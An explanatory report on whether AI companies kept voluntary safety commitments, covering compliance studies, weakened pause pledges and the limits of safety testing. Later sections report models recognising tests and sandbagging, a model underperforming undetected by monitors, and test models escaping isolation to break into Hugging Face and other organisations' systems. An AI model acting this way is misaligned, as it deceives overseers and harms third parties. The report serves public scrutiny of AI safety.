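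AI companies could still adopt some of INPO's methods without a new law. Engineers from Google and Anthropic could spend two weeks at Microsoft checking who has access to its model weights, and then report to its chief executive. Microsoft might object to showing its systems to rivals, though using inspectors from a jointly funded institute could reduce that problem. Because of competition law, the companies would need legal advice before agreeing on penalties. If Microsoft ignored a bad report, the inspectors would need somewhere to take it. INPO could go to the NRC, but American AI companies had no equivalent regulator in 2023.

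## Have the companies done what they promised?

AI companies have kept some of the promises they made in 2023, but outsiders cannot tell whether they have kept many of the others. The largest developers publish reports on their models' abilities and describe at least some of their red-teaming, but they disclose much less about how they protect model weights. Several have also weakened their promises to pause development if a model became too dangerous.

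### Sixteen companies and 30 indicators

Wang, Huang and colleagues made the first comprehensive check of whether companies had kept the White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on the original wording. For example, they split the commitment on model weights into three questions about secure storage, threats from the company's own staff and limits on access.

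The researchers then scored all 16 signatories:

1. They collected each company's blog posts, model cards, technical reports and policies, and used an AI search tool to find more. They counted only documents that the company itself had released by 31 December 2024.
2. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation to justify each score.
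3. A company got 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes. It got 0 if the documents were inadequate or if the researchers found none.
4. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. All four researchers discussed the rest until they agreed.

An agreement rate of 75.6% is lower than it sounds, because two people answering by coin toss would agree about half the time. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. If two specialists with the same documents often disagree about whether a company has kept its word, customers and journalists will too.

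OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, compared with more than 15 months for the others. Wang and colleagues give the average as 53% in the paper's results but 52% in the abstract on the journal's website.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
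|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 92% | 14 companies got full marks |
| Public reports | 64% | All 16 reported their models' abilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on harm to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a standing arrangement to share non-public information with the government |
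| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every danger on the White House's list |
| Useful applications | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens to understand AI |
| Rewards for outsiders who find faults | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting weights | 17% or 23% | No frontier developer got full marks |

The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The forum publishes technical reports partly meant to help companies keep voluntary commitments, so membership may have helped. But membership could itself earn a company two of the 30 points, for sharing information with other companies and for belonging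 to a forum that shares information about risks. That would account for about seven percentage points of the gap.

### Two averages to treat with care

The 92% score for labelling partly reflects points given by default. Half of the 16 companies make no models that produce pictures or sound, and they generally got the points automatically. Anthropic, for instance, got four out of four because it had nothing to label. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%, still higher than for any other commitment, though one of them, Apple, scored zero. Many of the eight use Content Credentials, an industry standard for attaching a record of origin to a file.

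The average score for protecting model weights is 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results. The difference matches a change in how the paper scores one company, Palantir, which sells data-analysis software. In the introduction, Wang and colleagues list Palantir among 11 companies that scored 0%. In the detailed tables, they give it 100% because, to their knowledge, it does not develop frontier models and so has no frontier model weights to protect.

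OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored two out of three, Amazon and Google each scored one out of three, and every other company except Palantir scored zero. The average of the 16 scores is 17% if Palantir gets zero and 23% if it gets 100%, but the higher average doesn't mean that any company's model weights are more secure. Excluding Palantir gives 18%, which is probably the fairest figure.

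### Published evidence and actual conduct

Wang and colleagues measured what companies had disclosed, which may differ from what they had done. Salesforce, for example, reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them because it had not shown that they covered misuse, harm to society and national security, though they may well have. A company may also have good reason not to disclose how it guards its weights, since a detailed description could help a thief. Still, at least one company had published something on each of the three questions about weights, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

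The sixth commitment is the exception because the companies promised to publish reports, so a missing report can itself be a broken promise. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps sell the models. Eleven published no safety evaluations, and even OpenAI got no point for reporting the limitations of its flagship model, o1.

However, a company could lose points over a model that its promise did not cover. The researchers scored each company on its flagship model, and for Microsoft they chose Phi-4, a deliberately small model. The July commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier, so Microsoft could argue that it had not promised a public report on Phi-4.

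The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, whatever else the company was doing. They questioned whether commitments as broad as this one mean anything.

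The researchers also disputed some of the companies' claims. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure, such as a private warning to other developers. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report security flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems.

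The scores cannot show what the commitments changed, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were already using red teams in the spring of 2023. The July signatories averaged 69% and the September signatories 45%, perhaps because the White House first approached the companies whose practices already matched the commitments. To measure the effect of signing, a researcher would need a record of each company's practices before July 2023, or a set of similar companies that had not signed. King and Lenox had both kinds of data when they studied chemical companies.

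Wang and colleagues suggested that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment on what they had done about each part of it. Anthropic already had a web page that listed its commitments beside the actions it had taken. Critics can use such a page as a starting point, though it does not prove that the actions were enough.

### Checks before 2025

The first systematic comparison covered the safety policies that six companies published in October 2023 at the British government's request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored them against 42 practices in the UK's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Fifteen researchers took part, and at least two checked each score. A policy earned two points for each practice it clearly met, one for each it might meet and none for each it failed to meet.

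| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% |
| Microsoft | 75% |
| OpenAI | 74% |
| Amazon | 58% |
| Meta | 48% |

Only one of the six companies, Anthropic, had published a policy on responsible capability scaling. Microsoft referred to a policy that OpenAI was still writing. Meta lost points mainly on protecting model weights and preventing misuse, which reflects its decision to let outsiders download its models. No company invited outsiders to examine its training data, and none had prepared to withdraw a model quickly in the worst case. All six met the practice "conduct research to advance AI safety", which led the reviewers to suspect that it was too vague.

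A low mark in this review did not mean that a company had broken a promise, because the UK had offered its practices as options to choose from. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* reproduces answers that the company sent by letter on 5 October, three weeks before the government published its list. The companies knew which nine areas interested the government, but may not have seen all 42 practices when they answered.

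Both studies relied on documents. A researcher tested conduct more directly in *How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting* (2024), sending companies test reports of faults to see whether their systems for receiving them worked. Most did badly. A company that merely listed an email address and answered queries would have come in the top five. The companies handled ordinary security flaws better than faults in the models themselves, such as a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards. Technical difficulty hardly explains the poor results, since the researcher found every company's press contact within minutes.

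Google and Nvidia got full marks in this test. Yet Wang and colleagues, who looked for bounties and prizes, gave Nvidia 0% for rewarding outsiders who find faults. Nvidia had an excellent way to receive reports but, as far as they could find, paid nothing for them. Anyone who quotes a single score for how well a company handles outside reports should therefore say what it measures.

In July 2024, a year after the White House commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, the magazine found more red-teaming and more watermarks, but it was unclear what the commitments themselves had changed. Wang and colleagues noted that the magazine found less progress on sharing information, public reports and outside reporting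 of faults, which largely matches their own results. Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan, told the magazine that companies were "nowhere near" developing safe and trustworthy AI (Hindi 2024, *Hickok*).

The same month, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. Google, Microsoft and Meta had programmes that technically met the commitment but excluded ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies, said that even a bounty with many such exclusions "arguably complies", because the promise was so loosely worded.

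Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger named in the White House text. Meta replied that it did not test for this specifically but did test whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which it could consider an earlier warning sign. That argument is scientifically reasonable, but it is a weaker defence of Meta's claim to have kept the promise, because the promise lists hacking and self-copying separately.

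### Reports under the G7 code

Since February 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has run a reporting scheme for the G7 code. Companies and other bodies answer 39 questions about how they find and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the first round produced 25 reports.

The reports are informative about common practice. The OECD (2025) found that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced methods, particularly for assessing risks to society. Watermarks and similar tools remained uncommon outside a few large firms, which is another reason to treat the 92% for labelling in the White House study with caution. *Shaping trustworthy AI*, from the OECD, found that firms selling to the public often published model cards, while firms selling to other businesses often gave such information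 only to their clients. Disclosure about training data was inconsistent.

The companies are hard to compare with one another. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined the 24 reports available by late November 2025, nine of them from Japan and seven from the United States. They ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Some marked several questions "not applicable". This flexibility let a firm with fewer than ten employees take part alongside OpenAI, but a customer would often be unable to tell which of two suppliers tested more thoroughly.

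The OECD checks that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. It "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", according to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. It can remove an organisation from its list for giving false information or acting against its own report, but somebody must first discover the problem, and the OECD has not promised to look for it. Bogen and colleagues recommended stronger verification. They also cited interviews by University of Tokyo researchers in which participating organisations objected to a proposal to score or rank the reports.

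In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version of the reporting form, mainly for small and medium-sized firms. More than 50 companies had pledged to complete it, according to the OECD (2026). More reports will give a fuller picture of the industry, but agreeing to fill in a form is a modest commitment.

### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

The most ambitious promises are in the companies' own safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. If tests showed, for instance, that a model could give someone real help in making a biological weapon, the model would move up a level and Anthropic would need stronger security and safeguards. If the company could not put those in place in time, it would pause training.

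This was an "if-then" commitment of the kind that Bengio and colleagues recommended a month later. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

That same month, governments turned the idea into a common pledge at the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to the Bletchley meeting. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including most of the leading American developers, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define the thresholds at which a risk became intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. If no safeguard could keep a model below the thresholds, the company would not develop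 or deploy it.

The Seoul text is stricter than the White House commitments, which required companies to test and report but not to act on the results. But each company sets its own thresholds and can rewrite its framework, so it can keep the promise to have a framework while making it less demanding.

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks shortly before the Paris summit. Elon Musk's xAI published only a draft and promised a finished version within three months. It took about six, and the Seoul commitments carried no penalty for lateness.

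### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy without the original pledge to pause. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model that lacked adequate safeguards if the company had no significant lead over its competitors. In return, the policy includes a public roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

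Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest safeguards would then set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. The company also found that testing had not produced the clear results its first policy had assumed. A test might fail to show whether a model was dangerous or safe, which made fixed thresholds hard to apply.

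The argument about competitors follows from the two-company example. The old pledge obliged Anthropic to keep testing even if its rival skipped the tests, which is the worst position in the table. A conditional pledge avoids that. But if every leading company will pause only when it is well ahead, none has to pause in a close race, which is when companies are most tempted to skip precautions.

Critics also objected to the loss of fixed thresholds. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told TIME that he understood the change and welcomed the plan for more open reporting, but worried that without such thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. In 2024 he had told Transformer that AI would eventually need "external assessments with teeth".

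Anthropic published its new policy and explained the change, so the public knew which promise the company had dropped. But the old pledge had already influenced people. A researcher who had joined the company or a legislator who had delayed a law because of it could not go back and change that decision in 2026.

OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, adding a clause that allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all signed the Seoul text, but according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), expert reviewers found that all four had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

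### Disputes over computing power, testing time and late reports

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team that would spend four years working out how to control AI systems much cleverer than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that share and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. OpenAI then moved the team's members to other groups.

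Altman's answer did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promise. The company had not published how much computing power it had in July 2023, or how much of the 20% the team should get each year, so nobody outside could calculate what the team should have received by then. In theory, OpenAI could have provided all of it in the fourth year. Once the team no longer existed, it was unclear who should receive the computing power.

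Two months later, there was a dispute over the time allowed for testing. Transformer cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week. An unnamed whistleblower said that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and that "we basically failed at the process". OpenAI told the Post that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. Both accounts may be accurate. The White House text requires red-teaming but sets no minimum time for it, so a hurried week of tests could count as compliance.

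Google drew criticism for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing a model card. Google told TechCrunch that the first release was experimental, that the company had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. Critics pointed out that the public was already using the model. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

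The argument is about what counts as a "release". If a company can call a model experimental while millions of people use it, it can postpone its safety report for as long as it likes. OpenAI relied on the word "frontier" instead in April 2025, when it published GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get one. That was defensible, because OpenAI had more capable models, but OpenAI itself decided which models counted as "frontier".

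Google published its report three weeks after the launch, so anyone deciding on launch day whether to trust the model with their company's data would have had to do so without it.

### The 2026 safety index

The newest independent assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. A panel of outside experts graded nine companies on areas such as risk assessment, governance and safety frameworks, and gave none of them higher than a C+.

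| Company | Grade | Score, where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | F | |

The scores come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Axios reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. But the reviewers judged that these frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, lacked independent audits or didn't clearly state who makes the decision. In the mock company network example, a framework with all three faults would not specify how much of the network the model must take over, who outside the company would check the test, or which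 executive would have to stop the release.

The Future of Life Institute regards public commitments as an unreliable guide to what companies do. It bases this view on findings that reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match how those companies did business or what they wanted from legislators.

The institute is not neutral. It published the 2023 pause letter and chooses what the index covers, although an independent panel awards the grades. According to Cumming (2025), five companies answered the index's survey for the first time in the previous edition. Their answers gave the reviewers information that had not been public.

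The grades also cover whether a company's safety practices are adequate, not only whether it kept its commitments, so a company can get a poor grade without breaking a promise. DeepSeek signed neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul text, so its F reflects weak or undisclosed safety practices. Mistral and xAI did sign at Seoul, so an F for either may also reflect broken commitments.

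## Would following the guidelines make an AI system safe?

Following the 2023 guidelines would probably make an AI system safer but would not make it safe. A company can test a model, publish the results and still release something dangerous. Tests also miss dangers, and the guidelines leave out some models and developers. In 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during the kind of safety tests that the guidelines recommend.

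### Process rules and outcome rules

A process rule specifies the steps a company must take, while an outcome rule sets a result it must achieve, such as keeping risk below a maximum level. For example, a process rule might require a restaurant to check and record its fridge temperature every morning, while an outcome rule might require it to keep the fridge below 5°C. A restaurant that records 11°C every morning follows the process rule but breaks the outcome rule.

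Most of the 2023 guidelines are process rules. Suppose a company builds a model that is unusually good at writing software.

1. It hires outside experts to red-team the model, and they use it to break into a mock hospital network in four attempts out of ten.
2. It adds a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking. The experts get past the filter in an afternoon.
3. It describes both findings in a system card, locks up the weights and offers a reward to anyone who reports further faults.
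4. It releases the model.

The company has tested its model, added a safeguard, reported, and protected the model's weights, yet criminals can now buy a tool for attacking hospitals. A rule based on outcomes, allowing skilled testers to succeed in no more than one attempt in 100, would have required the company to withhold the model, but someone would have had to choose and defend that limit.

AI companies' safety frameworks typically have no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. The thresholds in these frameworks mostly describe what a model can do. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, for example, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in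 many well-protected systems without human help.

GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach that level, so the company released it with stronger protections in September 2026. But the threshold does not specify how much risk may remain with those protections in place, so OpenAI had to judge for itself whether they were good enough. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check such a judgement before a release.

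### What a clean test result means

A model that breaks into a mock network once shows that it can do so, but one that fails 300 times may still succeed on the next attempt, or when someone asks in a different way.

A chatbot can pass every test conversation and still give many dangerous answers once it is in use. If it gives dangerous advice in one out of every 100 conversations about medicines, the chance that 300 test conversations all go well is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A tester who sees 300 good conversations can therefore be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. If people have a million conversations about medicines with the chatbot each day, a rate just below 1% still means nearly 10,000 dangerous answers a day.

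After *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on a model's failure rate is still about 3/*n*. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million conversations, a company would need about three million such tests.

This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and they often don't:

- Testers have limited time and access. A red team might have two weeks, while a criminal group can keep trying for a year. Bengio and colleagues reported that the results also depend on who is in the team, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. They warned that "the absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low".
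- Users find better prompts. One project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from the public. Developers train their models to resist the attacks they know about, and people then invent others.
- Companies add tools after release. A model that passed its tests as a chatbot may later get a web browser, access to email and the ability to run programs. Since it is still the same model, the White House commitment to red-team new models arguably doesn't require a fresh round of tests.
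- Test scores can measure the wrong thing. In one study, researchers retrained language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests hardly changed.

A conscientious company could reduce all four problems by paying for longer tests and repeating them whenever it adds a tool, but the tests would still cover only a sample of an enormous number of possible conversations.

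### Models that recognise tests

An AI model might behave differently in tests, as the Volkswagen diesel cars did, but without anyone programming it to. Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. In some experiments, models also did worse on tests than elsewhere, which researchers call "sandbagging".

Recent system cards describe the same difficulty. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the model appeared largely able to tell evaluations from real use. Anthropic reported that the effects on the model's behaviour had been modest so far, but it thought the trend deserved close attention. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that a model's awareness of being tested limits what its behavioural tests can show.

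OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI had instructed the model to do this, so the result is not evidence that Astra does it unprompted. But it means a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation is less reassuring than it was in 2023.

More tests of the same kind would add little if the model recognises them all as tests. Developers can instead make tests more realistic, or monitor what models do in real use. OpenAI chose to monitor all external use of Astra that involves tools. Such monitoring may catch harmful behaviour that the tests missed, but only after the model is in use.

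### Models and developers outside the guidelines

Full compliance would also leave several groups of models untouched.

If the scope clause in the July White House commitments refers to the frontier on the day of release, a company can skip the tests for a model that would have been the world's most capable a year earlier. Such a model may still be dangerous. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

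Some governments define the most capable models by the computing power used to train them. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that developers can now also improve a model by using more computing power each time it answers. A model could therefore stay below a training threshold and still have the abilities that worried the people who set the threshold.

The White House commitments tied red-teaming and public reports to the release of a model. But leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, and their staff may use them for months before these commitments apply. The UK government's list of optional practices handled this better because it suggested assessing risks and informing the government before and during training.

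Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the right skills can remove its safeguards. If the model turns out to have a dangerous fault, copies with the fault will remain in circulation even if the developer releases a fix, whereas a developer that runs the model only on its own servers can fix it for every user at once. The White House commitment on protecting weights doesn't address these problems, because it covers only unreleased weights.

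Publishing a model's weights also has large benefits. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patients' records to an outside company, and independent researchers can study it closely. Some developers therefore ask how much a release would add to the risk from models already available. This seems reasonable for a single release, but ten successive releases that each raise the risk by 5% would raise it by 63% in total.

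Developers can take precautions before publishing weights. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained versions of them for harmful purposes, as an attacker might, and reported that these versions did not reach its "High" capability threshold. Bengio and colleagues also cited research in which removing dangerous material from the training data was ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added afterwards.

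Some developers, such as DeepSeek, never signed the code. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests. A developer that hasn't signed one code may follow another, and 17 Chinese companies published their own safety pledges in December 2024. But if one capable developer takes no precautions, criminals can use its model, however careful the others are.

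### Models under test that broke into real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills on computers that should have been isolated from the internet. The models bypassed the isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never intended to release was mainly responsible. It had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. Nobody had told it to attack Hugging Face, and it was largely looking for answers to the test.

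An OpenAI team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May. But the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant it was, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm three days later, and on 21 July the company announced that its models were responsible.

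*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest was in April. The models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, although they had been told in their instructions that they could not. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. Such cases are easy to miss even in a company's own records, since a reviewer who read 1,000 of the runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six.

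Most of the time, Anthropic's models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. A model that confuses tests with reality can therefore cause harm by behaving well only in tests or by attacking real computers that it thinks are part of a test. In one incident, the model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while in another, a newer model stopped. Anthropic found this encouraging but cautioned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

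The problem extended beyond two companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) counted four cases at Anthropic by the end of September and noted that Meta had also disclosed a test in which a model reached beyond its environment.

### Would any 2023 clause have prevented the incidents?

The White House commitment on red-teaming would not have prevented these incidents, because OpenAI and Anthropic were following it when they tested whether their models could hack. Developers often switch off some safeguards for such tests to measure what the underlying model can do. A thorough test may therefore involve running a model in its most dangerous form.

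The commitment on weights was meant to guard against thieves and disloyal employees, but in this case a running model got out. The commitment on public reports applies only when a company releases a model, so it did not require OpenAI to publish a report on its research model.

The G7 code comes closer, because the G7 asked developers to run their tests in secure environments. If the environments had been secure, the models could not have reached anyone else's systems. But the G7 did not define "secure". OpenAI had controls, and Anthropic thought its models had no internet access, so both companies could have claimed in good faith to be following the code.

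The security guidelines from CISA and the NCSC might have helped Anthropic in particular, because they include advice on checking suppliers. Anthropic concluded that carefully checking every route to the internet and monitoring the tests live could have exposed the problem sooner. The guidelines offered less protection at OpenAI, where the models exploited previously unknown flaws.

None of the 2023 clauses revealed OpenAI's incident either, because the victim disclosed it first. But the White House had also asked developers to warn each other about risks, and the events of July suggest that this works. Anthropic had overlooked its earliest incident since April, but it started its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and had identified all three incidents by the next day. If OpenAI had understood what its staff saw in May and told other developers, Anthropic might have found its first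 case about two months earlier.

Independent scrutiny came later and was limited. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The missed signs in May fell outside that week, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of them.

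Companies and the White House have since filled some of the gaps. OpenAI now requires a model to pass tests of its behaviour before staff can use it internally. It also built a new test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task goes beyond what it is authorised to do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but it is on one test that OpenAI designed, and it doesn't show how Astra would behave in situations the test doesn't cover.

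In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House under which they should ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. The 2023 commitments contained no such clause, and it was added after this kind of harm had already occurred.

### No rule guarantees safety

A defender of the guidelines could fairly reply that this standard is too high, because binding rules don't guarantee safety either. Regulators had certified the Boeing 737 MAX as safe, but two crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. People still saw a need for airline safety rules after the crashes.

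Imperfect precautions can also add up to good protection. Suppose a company has three safeguards that each stop 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets through all three. But if any trick that defeats the first safeguard also defeats the second, one attack in 100 gets through. The benefit of each extra safeguard therefore depends on how different it is from the others.

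Anthropic's incidents offer some support for this view, since the company reported that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did during the tests. Safety frameworks have probably helped too. In 2025, when developers could not rule out that their new models had crossed a danger threshold, they added protections as a precaution. Without a framework, some of them might have treated an unclear result as permission to go ahead.

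The guidelines can lower the risk, but nobody knows by how much. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how well the main practices work outside the laboratory, partly because developers report few incidents. A company that has cut a risk by 90% may have made its model safe enough, but if the risk was very large to begin with, the public may still face an intolerable danger.

### Could AI have rules like those for aircraft and medicines?

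Makers of large airliners have to show that a failure capable of destroying the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They cannot fly a test aircraft for that long, so engineers measure how often pumps, sensors and other parts fail, and calculate how each failure would affect the rest of the aircraft.

AI developers cannot yet do a comparable calculation. Bengio and colleagues explained that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and cannot give robust numerical assurances that a model will avoid a given harmful behaviour. Unlike a metal part, an AI model also has human adversaries, who may find new prompts that make it fail.

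Medicines may be a better comparison. Regulators approve some drugs even though nobody fully understands how they work, because trials have measured what happened to the patients who took them. A regulator could treat an AI health adviser the same way. Doctors would review its answers to thousands of real patients and count the dangerous ones, and the regulator would keep it off the market if there were too many. Researchers have already studied medical models in more than 300,000 real interactions and found unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong test scores.

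This approach works for harms that are common enough to count, which could include bad medical advice, biased hiring decisions and perhaps everyday fraud. But no regulator could run a trial to measure the risk that a model helps someone start a pandemic. For the most serious dangers, developers still have to rely on capability tests and layers of safeguards, whose results are much harder to quantify.

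## What changes when a voluntary code gains legal force?

Once a promise has legal force, outsiders can demand the company's internal records and ask for a penalty or a court order. A new law is not always needed, because existing rules on misleading statements and carelessness cover some voluntary promises. California and the European Union have passed laws aimed at AI developers, and New York and Illinois are following. Even under these laws, the company usually decides how much risk is acceptable.

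Suppose a company states on its website that independent experts test every major model for dangerous capabilities before release. It then falls behind a rival and releases a model that no outsider has tested. Under the White House commitments alone, the company risks only bad publicity.

### Broken promises as deception

American law has long banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. It has to prove three things:

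1. The company made a claim or left out something important. The sentence about independent experts is a claim. "We take safety seriously" is probably too vague to be one.
2. The claim was likely to mislead a reasonable customer. Anyone who read the website would assume that outsiders had tested the new model.
3. The claim was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what customers bought or did. The FTC presumes this for explicit claims, but the company can dispute it. Someone choosing a chatbot for help with homework may not care whether experts tested its knowledge of viruses.

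The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that a customer lost money.

The FTC usually orders the company to stop, often as part of a settlement. A first offence may therefore cost little, particularly since a 2021 Supreme Court decision removed one of the FTC's main ways of recovering customers' money. Breaking the order is much more expensive. Facebook accepted an FTC order in 2012 after the agency accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

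A company can face penalties over a voluntary code even if the code itself sets none. President Trump called the White House accord of September 2026 "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). If a signatory falsely advertised that it followed the accord, the FTC could still treat the advertisement as deceptive.

But deception law applies only to what a company has said. A rival that never mentioned outside testing can skip it without deceiving anyone. A company can also withdraw a promise openly, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. It would then be hard to argue that later customers had relied on the old wording.

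### The FTC's investigation of AI companies

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating the AI industry for unfair or deceptive conduct. Two weeks later it sent formal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cited an unnamed source who said each ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials.

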